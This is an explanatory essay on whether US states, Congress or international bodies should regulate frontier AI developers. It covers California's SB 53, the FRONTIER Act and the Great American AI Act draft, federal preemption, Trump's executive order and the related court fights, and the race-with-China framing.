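# Which level of government should oversee frontier AI, and how the contest for national leadership shapes the answer

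## Frontier AI and the levels at which it can be overseen

Frontier AI usually refers to the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. A handful of companies, most of them American, build these models, which are used in products such as ChatGPT and Claude. Brookings, a research institute in Washington, describes them as large systems that developers train on vast datasets and then reuse across many applications. The legislators who have written laws specifically for these models worry mostly about rare and very large harms, such as a model helping someone build a biological weapon or breaking into computer networks without anyone directing it.

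It is not obvious which level of government should decide what developers must do about the dangers of frontier AI. It could be a state or province, a national government, or a body above the nation such as the European Union. In the United States, this question has led to a long dispute over whether federal law should replace state law. Part of that dispute is about whether the country must stay ahead of its rivals in AI and how safety rules would affect its lead.

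### Who the laws cover, and what they ask

A statute needs a test that a company can apply to itself, preferably before it starts training. American legislators have mostly chosen computing power as that test. California's SB 53, which became law in September 2025, covers models trained with more than 10^26 (a hundred trillion trillion) operations, counting both the original training run and later fine-tuning, according to the text in AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025). A chip that performed a million billion operations every second would need about 3,200 years to reach that threshold, so developers run many thousands of chips at once.

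Anyone who trains such a model is a frontier developer. SB 53 places heavier duties on large frontier developers, those whose revenue (with affiliates) exceeded 500 million dollars in the previous year. Utah's HB 286, which died in the state senate in 2026, used the same 10^26 and 500-million-dollar thresholds, as Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026) reported. The FRONTIER Act, a bill in the US House of Representatives, keeps the 10^26 threshold but changes the financial one. The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) sets its "large" tier at 50 million dollars in revenue plus a billion dollars in spending on AI development, both over 36 months. A young company with 300 million dollars in revenue and 5 billion in such spending would therefore fall outside California's upper tier but within the federal one.

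Computing power is a rough proxy for danger. California's legislature conceded in SB 53 that models from smaller companies, or models behind the frontier, may pose catastrophic risk in future. The state's Department of Technology must review the law's definitions every year. The federal bill, the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), would let its regulator raise the thresholds but not lower them.

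Both texts define catastrophic risk in nearly the same words, as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute materially to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. In that incident, the model must also have helped with weapons of mass destruction, committed a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escaped the control of its developer or user.

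Oversight of that risk can take four forms. The mildest is a published safety plan, in which the developer explains how it tests for dangerous capabilities and what it does when it finds them. SB 53 requires large developers to follow the plans they publish but lets them choose their own risk thresholds. The second is incident reporting, which California requires within 15 days, or within 24 hours if someone's life is in imminent danger. The third is an outside audit. An auditor may check only whether the company followed its plan, or may judge whether the plan was good enough, which is much harder and requires expertise that far fewer people have. The fourth is a power to delay or stop a model, which SB 53 does not include but the FRONTIER Act would give to the Secretary of Commerce.

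### Three levels, and an American quarrel

The subnational level consists of states, provinces and cities. National governments have legislatures, regulators and, often, technical bodies. The American technical body is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a Commerce Department office that tests frontier models by voluntary agreement. The international level includes treaties, looser forms of cooperation, and the European Union, the only body at this level with a binding AI statute. The EU's AI Act of 2024 presumes that general-purpose models pose "systemic risk" if they are trained with more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of the American threshold, and puts the European Commission in charge of supervising them.

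The dispute over oversight at the lowest level, the states, is mainly American, partly for constitutional reasons. US states hold the police power, a general authority to legislate for health, safety and welfare that the federal government lacks. *Reclaiming Constitutional Authority of Algorithmic Power* (Mei and Broyde, 2025) contrasts Europe's central, rights-based rules with an American habit of treating state experiments as a source of legitimacy, and criticizes both. The dispute is also American because OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta all have their headquarters in California, so a state law there reaches many of the most important companies, and Congress has passed no frontier AI law of its own. New York also enacted safety rules for developers in 2025, according to Bloomberg Government's *Trump AI Framework Irks State Lawmakers Fearing Weaker Rules*. President Trump responded that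 the country "MUST have one Federal Standard" (quoted in Washington Legal Foundation, 2026).

California's SB 53 overrides any rule on frontier developers' catastrophic risk that a city or county in the state adopted in 2025 or later. The law does not apply where federal law preempts it.

### Preemption, with an invented example

Federal law can displace state law, which is called preemption, because a clause of the US Constitution makes federal law supreme. The Congressional Research Service's *Federal Preemption* (2023) distinguishes express preemption, where Congress states in a statute that it displaces state law, from implied preemption, which courts infer when federal regulation fills a whole field, as with nuclear safety, or when a state law conflicts with a federal one.

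Suppose a state requires every large frontier developer to hire an outside auditor twice a year. What happens to that rule depends on Congress.

A moratorium bars states from making or enforcing AI laws for a set period. Franklin's audits would stop, and unless Congress had replaced them with a federal audit, no law would require one until the period ended. The moratorium that the Senate rejected in 2025, examined in Hung's *State Autonomy in AI Governance* (2026), would have lasted ten years. A later House draft proposed three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). Fu and Phillips-Robins's *When Should Congress Preempt State AI Law?* (2025) argues that much of the debate about moratoriums confuses them with preemption in general. When Congress has displaced state law on a new technology, it has typically supplied a federal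 rule instead. The paper adds that the Supreme Court does not let Congress bar state laws in a field unless Congress also creates a federal scheme that regulates private actors there.

Suppose Congress requires one audit a year. If the federal rule is a ceiling, states may not exceed it, so Franklin's second audit is void and the developer hires an auditor once a year. If the rule is a floor, states may exceed it, so Franklin keeps both its audits, but the rule would override a neighbouring state's requirement of one audit every three years. ChangeLab Solutions, a public health law group, cites the Clean Water Act as an existing floor because it overrides weaker state pollution standards and leaves stricter ones in place.

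Under a federal floor, someone must decide which law is more protective, a difficulty that Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) raises. If Franklin required two audits but accepted less qualified auditors, it would be unclear whether its law was stricter or weaker than the federal rule. The question matters now because the FRONTIER Act's Democratic sponsor is rewriting the bill, which began with a ceiling on several subjects, to preempt only less stringent state laws (Lau, Frame and colleagues, *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, 2026).

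Finally, Congress could require its yearly audit and write nothing about state law, in which case ordinary conflict rules apply. A developer can obey both governments by being audited twice, so Franklin's law would probably survive, unless a court decides that Congress meant one audit to be the right balance and that a second obstructs its purpose. If Franklin also required developers to give the auditor their model files and a federal security rule forbade it, nobody could comply with both, and Franklin's requirement would be preempted. *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (Keith, 2026) reports that Alan Butler, who runs the Electronic Privacy Information Center, argued for this arrangement over broad preemption, provided that the federal law is strong.

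### Which level suits which task

The general tests for assigning a task to a level of government are older than AI. They are how far the harm spreads, how much duplicated work a single office would avoid, who has the relevant knowledge, and how much there is still to learn from trying different rules in different places. Fu and Phillips-Robins apply similar considerations and conclude that many uses of AI, such as mortgage screening or self-driving cars, suit the states, while model development is a national industry with the strongest case for federal rules. The country's governors drew a similar line in November 2026. PYMNTS's *Governors Urge Congress to Preserve State Authority in National AI Framework* summarises their position as federal oversight for risks of national and international scope, with states free to govern uses in areas they already oversee.

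The best-known formal version is the decentralisation theorem from the economist Wallace Oates's *Fiscal Federalism* (1972). It holds that local governments, each choosing the efficient level of a public service for its own residents, do at least as well as a central government that imposes one level on everybody. This is because each place gets the level that is best for it, and a single national level can match that only if the same level is best everywhere.

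But the result holds only if the benefits and costs of the service stay inside the jurisdiction that chooses it, and if central provision is no cheaper than local provision. It also requires that the central government be unable or unwilling to vary its rule from place to place, and that local governments choose what is efficient for their residents.

A simple model shows what happens when the first condition fails. Suppose each unit of strictness *q* in a state's safety rules benefits that state by *a* and the rest of the country by *b*, and the total cost is *q*²/2. A state acting alone chooses *q* = *a*, but the best choice for the country is *a* + *b*, so the country loses *b*²/2 in net benefit. A uniform national rule, set at *b* plus the average *a*, accounts for the spillover but fits no state exactly, and its average loss is half the variance of *a* across states. The national rule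 therefore does better when *b*² is larger than that variance. For a risk like an engineered pandemic, *b* is enormous, and there is little reason to think that states differ much in how strongly their residents want to avoid one.

The sign of *b* matters as much as its size. If one state's strictness protects people elsewhere, a floor at the national figure is better than a uniform rule at the same figure, because any state that goes further moves closer to what is best for the country. If strictness mainly harms people elsewhere, by delaying products that people in every state use, then *b* is negative, states left alone will be too strict, and a ceiling makes sense. Much of the American dispute is about which of these is true. The model also makes state oversight look better than it should by assuming that each state can have its own level of safety. A developer usually trains one AI model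 for the whole country, so Franklin's audit examines the same model that people in the next state use.

The European Union uses the principle of subsidiarity, set out in Article 5 of the Treaty on European Union, to decide which level of government should act. Outside its exclusive powers, the Union may act only if member states cannot sufficiently achieve the objective and the Union can achieve it better because of the objective's scale or effects. The burden of proof is therefore on the Union. When the European Commission proposed the AI Act in 2021, it argued that AI products circulate freely across borders and that diverging national rules would obstruct them. American law has only a weak counterpart, a presumption that Congress did not mean to displace the states' traditional powers. The Congressional Research Service notes that the Supreme Court has invoked this presumption inconsistently,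 and Congress can overcome it by stating its intent clearly.

### Competitive framing

None of these tests involves foreign rivals, but competitive framing presents AI policy as a contest between nations that one's own country must win. A draft presidential order of November 2025, quoted in MultiState's *An Analysis of 2025 State AI Laws & Federal Preemption*, aimed to "enhance America's global AI dominance" through a "minimally burdensome, uniform" national framework. Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) reported that Matt Schruers, head of the Computer & Communications Industry Association, praised the White House's later proposal to Congress for stressing "the urgency of advancing U.S. leadership".

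Talk of a race often combines three claims that need separate evidence. The first is that other countries are trying to reach the same goal first. The second is that winning matters, which depends on what a lead of some months would buy and how long the advantage would last. The third is that rules slow down the companies developing AI, which can be false even if the other two claims are true. An audit might delay a two-year project by a week or by six months. Such delays shrink a country's lead only if its rivals avoid them, so a rule that also binds foreign developers would shrink it less.

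People accept some of the claims without the rest. Representative Erin Houchin, a Republican, said that "America must lead the world in artificial intelligence" in a statement from the Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte, while supporting the FRONTIER Act, which includes audits and incident reports. Rules can also be "uniform" without being "minimally burdensome". The complaint that fifty sets of rules are too many supports having one set, which could be strict.

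### The American dispute, July 2025 to December 2026

| Date | Event | Source |
|---|---|---|
| July 1, 2025 | The Senate votes 99 to 1 to strip a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws from a budget bill. | Broadband Breakfast |
| September 29, 2025 | California enacts SB 53. | AGORA |
| November 2025 | House leaders plan to put preemption into the annual defence bill. | MultiState |
| December 11, 2025 | Trump signs Executive Order 14365 against "onerous" state AI laws. | Broadband Breakfast |
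| By the end of 2025 | New York enacts its own safety law for developers. | Bloomberg Government |
| January 9, 2026 | The Justice Department sets up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. | Washington Legal Foundation |
| February 12, 2026 | The White House writes to Utah's Senate majority leader to oppose HB 286. | Broadband Breakfast |
| March 20, 2026 | The White House sends out a legislative framework for a single national standard. | Broadband Breakfast |
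| May 14, 2026 | Colorado's governor signs a lighter replacement for the state's 2024 AI Act. | Broadband Breakfast |
| June 4, 2026 | Representatives Obernolte and Trahan propose a three-year preemption of state laws in a draft bill. | Roll Call |
| July 1, 2026 | The Federal Trade Commission seeks comment on a policy statement that treats some state AI laws as preempted. | Broadband Breakfast |
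| July 23, 2026 | Obernolte and Trahan introduce the FRONTIER Act. | Broadband Breakfast |
| November 3, 2026 | Democrats win majorities in both chambers of Congress. | Lau and colleagues |
| November 19, 2026 | Trahan publishes a summary that turns the bill's ceiling into a floor. | Broadband Breakfast |
| November 22, 2026 | The National Governors Association asks Congress for a framework that preserves state authority. | PYMNTS |
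| December 1, 2026 | Two of three speakers on a Washington panel doubt that Congress will pass an AI law within a year. | Keith |

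## The case for one light national rulebook that replaces state law

The Trump administration and trade groups such as the Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA) want Congress to pass a single AI law that requires little of companies and replaces state rules on the same subjects. Their best argument starts from the fact that a developer trains a frontier model once, at enormous cost, and sells it in every state.

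Under state regulation, one large state can end up setting the rules for the whole country. Suppose forty-nine states would accept one month of safety testing before a release and the fiftieth demands four. The developer could hold the model back in that state alone, as companies have sometimes done in Europe. But if the state is as big as California or New York, the developer may well prefer a single launch date, and then everybody waits four months. S&P Global describes a letter in which two members of Congress, Gabe Evans and Nick Langworthy, made this complaint about New York's RAISE Act, arguing that the law's reach makes the state a "de facto national regulator".

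State AI laws can also affect people who never consented to them. Roughly one American in seventeen lives in New York, and the rest cannot vote out its legislators. This objection is strong against a state law that makes a product worse or delays it for the whole country, but much weaker against one that prevents catastrophes, because people in other states are protected too. It hardly applies to a duty to publish a safety plan, which is a large part of California's SB 53, because publication alone does not change the model that people in other states use.

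Small firms also object that much of the cost of compliance is fixed. If following one state's AI law cost any company $100,000 a year in lawyers and paperwork, and twenty states passed different laws, a company operating in all of them would pay $2 million a year. That would be 0.002 percent of revenue for a company that takes in $100 billion, but 40 percent for a start-up that takes in $5 million. According to Keith, Matt Schruers, who runs CCIA, told a Washington panel that smaller businesses might withdraw from some states. Schruers added that states may define AI products differently, and that some online safety laws require companies to verify users' ages while restricting the personal information they would need to do it.

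The start-up argument applies to some state laws far better than others. Few start-ups train frontier models, so SB 53 hardly affects them. The argument applies better to Colorado's AI Act of 2024, which also placed duties on businesses that merely used AI to make decisions about jobs or health care. Industry groups are concerned about such broader laws too. CCIA, which estimates on its own assumptions that preemption would produce about $600 billion in federal savings through 2035, counted 131 state AI laws enacted in 2025, according to Broadband Breakfast. It has also had trouble stopping these laws one at a time. In May 2026 it asked Connecticut's governor to veto a broad AI bill, but he signed it.

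Supporters also argue that foreign policy and defence are federal responsibilities. State officials do not negotiate with foreign governments or control exports, and they generally lack access to classified intelligence about what rivals can do with a model. If a model could break into military networks, a state that forced its developer to describe that ability in public might help attackers. California's legislators anticipated this problem and let developers redact their published documents to protect national security. But the people best placed to judge a military risk mostly work for the federal government. Many supporters add that America is in a race with China.

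These arguments all support having one rulebook, but it could be a strict one. The case for a light one also assumes that officials who write detailed rules in advance will often guess wrong about a technology that changes every few months. Free State Foundation (2026), a think tank that supports the White House's plan, wants a federal framework without "ex ante heavy-handed regulation", meaning rules imposed before any harm has occurred. On this view, ordinary laws against fraud or negligence can deal with the harms that do occur. That is plausible for a chatbot that cheats customers, who can sue and get their money back, but much less plausible for a model that helps to start a pandemic.

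### Two failures in Congress

House Republicans first tried to block state AI laws without writing a federal rule to replace them. In May 2025 they passed a budget bill with a ten-year moratorium on enforcing those laws. Instead of a direct ban, the Senate version put federal broadband funding at risk for states that kept regulating AI. A late compromise to cut the period to five years fell apart. On July 1, the Senate voted 99 to 1 for an amendment by Marsha Blackburn, a Tennessee Republican, to strip the moratorium from the bill.

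That vote shows less opposition to preemption than it seems to. Ted Cruz, who had led the push for the moratorium in the Senate, voted to remove it once he had lost. The moratorium also included no federal rules to replace state law, so senators did not reject a national standard that had them. Still, supporters of preemption could not pass the moratorium even with Republican majorities in both chambers.

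House leaders tried again in November 2025 to pass preemption, this time through the annual defence bill, which often includes unrelated measures because Congress passes it every year. Members of both parties objected, and the final text in early December contained no preemption. Trump signed Executive Order 14365 on December 11.

### What the executive order does

In his order *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2025), Trump wrote, "To win, United States AI companies must be free to innovate without cumbersome regulation". He complained that state laws add up to fifty regimes, which are hardest on start-ups; that some, such as Colorado's ban on "algorithmic discrimination", force companies to build ideological bias into models; and that some regulate conduct beyond the state's borders.

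The order's first tool is the AI Litigation Task Force, a group of Justice Department lawyers whose only job is to challenge state AI laws. They may argue that a law unconstitutionally regulates interstate commerce, that existing federal regulations preempt it, or that it is otherwise unlawful.

Trump also gave the Secretary of Commerce 90 days to publish an evaluation of state AI laws that identifies the "onerous" ones. The list must at least include laws that make AI models alter "truthful outputs" and laws that may compel companies to disclose information in breach of the First Amendment's free speech protections. The deadline was March 11, 2026, as Axios' *Justice Department joins xAI challenge to Colorado AI law* (2026) noted. Under the order, the list determines which states lose broadband money, and its publication starts the countdown to a deadline for the Federal Communications Commission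 (FCC).

The broadband money comes from Broadband Equity, Access, and Deployment (BEAD), a $42.45 billion program Congress created in 2021. States have not needed all of it to build networks, and about $21 billion remained in September 2026, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Some Remaining BEAD Funds to be Used on New Bidding Round* (2026). States hope to spend part of the remainder on "non-deployment" activities such as job training and telehealth. Under the order, a state with an AI law on the Commerce list is ineligible for those funds, "to the maximum extent allowed by Federal law". Trump also told agencies to consider attaching similar conditions to their other grants. A state that already had an offending law could keep such a grant by agreeing not to enforce the law while receiving the money.

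Some states have a lot of money at stake. Keith (2026) reported in *Senators Press NTIA on BEAD Non-Deployment Funds* that New Hampshire received $18.6 million to build broadband and has nearly $200 million left over. But as of September 30, 2026, the Commerce Department still had not issued its guidance on the money, and a bipartisan group of senators was complaining about the wait. A state therefore cannot know whether an AI law will cost it funding, and that uncertainty may itself discourage legislators from passing one. House Energy and Commerce Democrats (2026) told the administration that withholding the funds over AI laws would be "blatantly unlawful" because Congress had appropriated them for other purposes. Withholding them would also closely resemble the funding condition that the Senate rejected in July 2025.

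The order's FCC provision is the most relevant to frontier AI. Trump told the commission's chairman, Brendan Carr, to open a proceeding on a possible national rule on what AI developers must report and disclose, which would override conflicting state laws. SB 53 consists mostly of reporting and disclosure requirements, so a federal standard could displace much of it. Carr said the next day that the commission would start the proceeding (Roy, 2025, *FCC to Start Mulling Federal AI Standards, Carr Says*).

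But the FCC regulates communications networks, and an AI model is not obviously one. Twenty-three state attorneys general told the commission that it has no authority here. They listed state laws on issues like AI-set rents and consumer scams, and argued that none was "remotely related to limiting the entry or operation of telecommunications networks", as quoted in Duane Morris' *23 State Attorneys General Urge FCC to Stand Down on AI Preemption*. Colorado's attorney general, Philip Weiser, led the group and threatened to sue over the executive order as a whole, according to Broadband Breakfast's *State Attorneys General to FCC*.

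Finally, Trump told the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) to explain when its own statute preempts state laws that require changes to truthful AI outputs, and told two of his advisers to draft legislation for Congress. He said the draft should not preempt otherwise lawful state laws on child safety, most data center matters, or how a state government buys and uses AI.

### The framework of March 2026

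The advisers' work became the White House's *National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence*, a short list of recommendations to Congress published on March 20, 2026. Just Security's *Beware the AI Preemption Trap* calls it "thin on details", which is fair, but the part on state law is reasonably specific about what Congress should preempt and what it should leave to the states.

States would lose the power to regulate AI development, which the document calls "an inherently interstate phenomenon with key foreign policy and national security implications". They also could not "unduly burden" people who use AI for something that would be lawful without it, or penalize a developer because somebody else used its model to break the law.

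States would keep their general police powers, including laws that prevent fraud and protect children and consumers, as long as those laws apply to everyone and do not single out AI. They could still use zoning laws to decide where data centers go, and they could set rules for their own use of AI in policing or schools.

A few examples show what the framework would leave to the states. A state could prosecute a man who uses a chatbot to defraud pensioners, because fraud is a crime with or without a chatbot, but it could not fine the chatbot's developer for his fraud. It is less clear whether a state could make landlords tell applicants when software has screened them. Landlords may lawfully screen applicants without AI, so the requirement would not survive if a court found it an undue burden, and the framework does not define "undue". SB 53 would almost certainly not survive, because it regulates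 the development of AI. Neither would Utah's HB 286, which the White House had already opposed in a letter that February.

It is less clear what would replace SB 53. The framework recommends that Congress create no new federal rulemaking body for AI and rely instead on existing agencies and industry-led standards, but no existing agency oversees the training of general-purpose models. The only passage on frontier models gives duties to the government, not developers. It recommends that national security agencies have the technical capacity to understand what the models can do and make plans to deal with any concerns, partly by consulting developers. The framework would not require developers to publish safety plans, report incidents or hire auditors, so it would set almost no national standard for catastrophic risk.

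Defenders could reply that the framework is a starting point for negotiation. Some Democrats did not dismiss it. Lawfare reported that Maria Cantwell, the senior Democrat on the Senate commerce committee, said it "identifies key areas to address". The FRONTIER Act, introduced four months later with a Republican sponsor, paired limits on state law with federal audits and incident reports. This suggests that at least some supporters of preemption thought the White House had offered too little.

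### The argument from interstate commerce

If Congress does not act, opponents of state AI laws can still ask courts to strike them down under a doctrine called the dormant Commerce Clause. The Constitution gives Congress the power to regulate commerce among the states, and courts have long inferred that states may not obstruct that commerce even when Congress has done nothing. The doctrine is strictest about protectionism, as when a state taxes milk from neighbouring states to help its own farmers.

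xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, used the doctrine against Colorado's AI Act in two ways. According to National Law Review's *DOJ Intervenes in Lawsuit Challenging Colorado’s ‘Algorithmic Discrimination’ Law* (2026), the company argued that the law reaches too far beyond the state, since it applies to any system that affects even one Colorado resident, wherever the developer built it. It also argued that the law fails a balancing test from *Pike v. Bruce Church* (1970), under which a court may strike down an even-handed state law if its burden on interstate commerce is clearly excessive compared with its local benefits.

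Both arguments must overcome *National Pork Producers Council v. Ross*, a 2023 Supreme Court decision. California had banned the sale of pork from pigs bred in very cramped conditions. Californians eat a lot of pork but produce hardly any, so farmers in other states bore nearly all the cost of new barns. The farmers' argument was nearly the same as the one about AI models. They said that they could not easily separate the meat bound for California from the rest, so one state was setting the rules for a national industry.

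The farmers lost. All nine justices rejected the idea that a state law treating local and outside sellers alike is automatically suspect because it has large practical effects in other states. That seriously weakens xAI's first argument. A challenger could try to use the narrower exception the Court left in place for laws that directly regulate transactions with no connection to the state, but a law about systems that affect Colorado residents has a connection to Colorado.

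The justices split on the balancing test, and the farmers lost by only five votes to four. Three of the five in the majority thought that judges cannot sensibly weigh farmers' costs against voters' moral objections to cruelty. The other two thought that the farmers had not shown a substantial enough burden. However, six of the nine justices preserved the test for other cases, so an AI company can still make the *Pike* argument. It might show a heavier burden than the farmers did if changing a model for one state means changing it for all of them. It would then have to persuade a court that this burden clearly exceeds the law's benefit. That seems hard with a law like SB 53, because its benefit is a lower chance of mass casualties and most of the companies it burdens have their headquarters in California.

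The Court also observed in *Ross* that Congress was free to regulate the pork trade. Congress is likewise free to regulate AI, and it has good reason to do so because frontier models cross state lines. After *Ross*, though, that is a rather weak reason for a court to act when Congress has not.

### Colorado, Minnesota and the FTC

Colorado's law was the first real test of the executive route. It required developers of "high-risk" systems, which play a substantial part in decisions in areas such as jobs, education or health care, to take reasonable care against discrimination. xAI sued on April 9, 2026, before the law was due to take effect on June 30. The Justice Department joined the suit on April 24, and its lawyers argued that the law threatened America's position as "the global AI leader" (Prentzel, 2026, *Justice Department joins Elon Musk’s xAI in effort to block Colorado AI*).

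The department's legal claim, however, was about equal protection. The department argued that Colorado required companies to guard against unintended discrimination while allowing some discrimination that promotes diversity, according to CNA's *US Justice Department intervenes in xAI challenge to Colorado tech law*. The docket in the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *xAI v. Weiser* shows that the department intervened under the Civil Rights Act of 1964, which lets the federal government join important equal protection suits. This theory would be of little use against frontier safety laws such as SB 53, which sorts companies by computing power and revenue and does not mention race or sex.

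Three days after the Justice Department joined, the court paused enforcement with all parties' agreement. Colorado's attorney general may not enforce the law, or any replacement passed in the same session, until 14 days after the court decides on a request from xAI for an injunction. xAI need not file that request until the state finishes writing the rules that implement the law. On May 14, Governor Jared Polis signed the replacement, which relies mainly on notices to consumers. The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a privacy group, said the replacement removes "many important safety and testing requirements", according to Broadband Breakfast. By mid-November, the docket showed no request for an injunction and no ruling.

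The administration can fairly count this as a success, since the law it most disliked never took effect. It is uncertain how much the lawsuit contributed. Colorado's legislators had already postponed the Act in August 2025, months before the executive order, because many of them and the governor wanted to change it. The suit probably added pressure on a state that was already retreating from the law. It set no precedent that would help the administration against another state.

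The FTC then targeted the old version of the law, which Colorado had already repealed (Sequeira, 2026). On July 1, it proposed a policy statement based on its power to stop deceptive business practices. The law firm Arnold & Porter (2026) explains that, in the FTC's view, a company may deceive its customers if it secretly steers a model's answers toward some goal, such as an ideological one, when customers expect the model to pursue their own. If a state requires a company to steer its model in that way, the commission sees a conflict with federal law. It concluded that a law like Colorado's is "impliedly preempted to the extent it conflicts with a federal regulatory scheme" (FTC, 2026).

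The commission's reasoning has a gap, because the steering is deceptive only if customers do not know about it. A company could tell them that its model follows Colorado's rules on discrimination, and it would then seem to comply with both governments. EFF (2026), a digital rights group, objected more broadly that the commission was violating the First Amendment by making itself a judge of which AI outputs are accurate, and that it cannot preempt state laws that Congress has not displaced. The comment period closed on July 31, and the statement was still a proposal in late November. Even in final form, it would have little bearing on a law that requires safety plans from developers but does not regulate their models' answers.

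The most informative court ruling so far concerns a Minnesota law that bans AI tools that generate realistic nude images of people from ordinary photographs, with penalties of $500,000 per violation. xAI sued in July 2026 on free speech grounds, and the Justice Department filed in its support (Constantin 2026, *DOJ backs xAI in fight over Minnesota nudify ban*). On September 4 the judge refused to block the law. AI Challenge Watch's *X.AI LLC v. Ellison* reports that the judge relied mainly on xAI's delay of about three months in suing after the law passed, and found no irreparable harm. The judge did not discuss whether xAI was likely to win the case. xAI appealed the same day. The decision leaves almost entirely open whether states may regulate AI, but it shows that federal support is not enough to get a state law suspended.

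### Can a president do this without Congress?

Critics say the executive route relies on a power the president does not have. The Constitution places itself, treaties, and the laws Congress makes under it above state law, but not a president's order to his own officials. Alan Butler, who runs EPIC, wrote a few days after the signing that "the president does not have the authority to 'eliminate' state laws", Broadband Breakfast reported.

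The administration's answer, so far as the order contains one, is that Trump did not claim that power. The order does not declare any state law void. It directs government lawyers to go to court, where judges decide whether a state law violates the Constitution or conflicts with existing federal rules. It also directs agencies to use powers Congress has already given them, and it calls for a statute from Congress. Trump presented the other steps as a stopgap until Congress passes that statute.

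This is a sound defence of the lawsuits, since the Justice Department needs no new statute to ask a court to strike down an unconstitutional state law. But Trump told the Task Force to pursue laws that are inconsistent with a "minimally burdensome" national policy, and being burdensome does not make a law unconstitutional. The lawyers must find an independent legal defect in each law they target. They found an arguable one in Colorado. Against SB 53, their most likely claim is that forced disclosure violates the First Amendment. The order mentions this argument, but nobody has yet won with it against a frontier safety law.

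The answer is weaker for the FTC and the FCC. A federal agency can preempt state law only within the authority Congress gave it, and Congress wrote both agencies' main statutes decades before commercial chatbots. The administration's preference for light regulation makes the problem worse, because a court can find that a state law conflicts with federal rules only if those rules exist, and there are hardly any on the safety of frontier models.

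## The case for a national law with binding safety duties

Some of the people who most want federal safety rules for frontier models would accept losing state laws to get them. Like the White House, they want a single national rulebook, but they want it to be strict. Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, have written the two most developed versions of such a law. Both would require developers to publish safety plans, open their records to outside auditors and report dangerous incidents.

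One argument for a national law is that a catastrophe such as an engineered pandemic would cross state lines, so even a careful state cannot protect its residents on its own.

Testing a model for dangerous abilities also takes knowledge that states do not have. If a model produces a plausible recipe for a nerve agent, someone has to judge whether it would work, and much of the knowledge this requires is classified. Cyber tests raise a similar difficulty, since a model may find a software flaw that an intelligence agency already knows about and has kept secret. *Congress Should Do Something* (Bullock, 2026) recounts that the White House has called for a voluntary program, led by the National Security Agency, to test the cyberattack abilities of frontier models before they are released.

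Charlie Bullock, a researcher at the Institute for Law & AI, bases his case mainly on the shortage of skilled people. He thinks AI could have extremely serious effects on national security within ten years, and possibly within two. He argues that only the federal government could handle the regulation needed then, and that it should start building expertise now because it cannot do so in a few months. As an example of what happens without that expertise, he cites Illinois, whose new safety law, SB 315, requires audits of large developers. The auditors must have "demonstrated competence", but the law does not explicitly let any agency define that. Since the developer chooses and pays its auditor, Bullock expects auditors to compete to cause the least trouble.

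He may be too pessimistic about the states. New York gave rulemaking power over frontier developers to its Department of Financial Services, which already supervises some large banks and insurers. But the department's staff know finance, and it would have to compete with AI companies for the few people who can test a model for biological or cyber risks.

Finally, the Constitution forbids states from making treaties, so only the federal government can agree to one on AI. American officials will be more likely to persuade other countries to audit their developers if the United States already audits its own.

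These are good reasons to have a capable federal regulator, but they do not show that states should stop regulating. Federal scientists could test models for weapons knowledge while California continued to collect incident reports. The stronger argument for preemption is political. Obernolte, who had supported the ten-year moratorium, spent months looking for a Democrat who would accept limits on state law. Trahan accepted them in exchange for duties on developers. Bullock calls the result a true compromise that everyone hates.

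### The Great American AI Act draft

The two released the Great American AI Act on June 4, 2026, as a discussion draft, a text that sponsors circulate for comment before they introduce a bill. Trahan wrote that she decided to support the draft because of Anthropic's Mythos model, announced in April with unprecedented cyber capabilities. Most of the draft's 269 pages deal with other matters, such as AI education and layoffs.

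The frontier rules would have applied to any company that had trained a model with more than 10^26 operations and had more than $50 million in revenue the year before. The heavier duties would have begun at $500 million, as in California. A well-funded laboratory that had not yet sold anything would have been fully exempt, which it is not under the state laws.

The U.S. House of Representatives' *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (2026) defined catastrophic risk using California's figures for casualties and property damage, but without California's requirement that the harm come from a single incident. Suppose a model, acting without human oversight, could carry out ten thousand thefts of $200,000 each. The losses would total $2 billion, twice the threshold for property damage, so the risk would count as catastrophic under the draft but probably not under California's law.

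Large developers would have had to write, publish and follow a safety plan, and the Commerce Department could have set minimum standards for it. California cannot set such standards. Bullock observes that Elon Musk's xAI complies with SB 53 by publishing a barebones plan that describes its precautions only in general terms, and he sees no realistic way for the state to require a better one.

A large developer would also have had to hire an independent verification organization, a private auditor licensed by CAISI. The first audit was due within a year of enactment, with another every six months, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*. The auditor would have checked whether the developer followed its plan and whether the plan was adequate, meaning that the model's expected benefits outweighed its catastrophic risk. Even a model that could cause enormous damage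 might pass this test. If a model had $200 billion in expected benefits and a 1 percent chance of causing $10 trillion in damage, its expected damage would be $100 billion, so an auditor who simply compared expected benefits with expected damage would approve it.

Developers would have had to report critical safety incidents to CAISI by California's deadlines, normally 15 days. New York and Illinois allow only 72 hours, so on this point the federal draft was weaker than two of the three state laws it would have replaced. But it defined incidents broadly, to include the failure of a model's safeguards even if nobody was hurt.

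Fines could reach $1 million a day for each violation. A company that broke one rule for a whole year would owe at most $365 million, about 1.8 percent of annual revenue for a developer that takes in $20 billion a year. Federal and state attorneys general could also seek injunctions.

CAISI would have needed far more money to do all this. The draft authorized $100 million a year from 2027 to 2029, nearly seven times the $15 million CAISI receives now, according to the Office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan's *Frequently Asked Questions* (2026). Congress would still have had to vote for the money each year, because an authorization permits funding but doesn't provide it.

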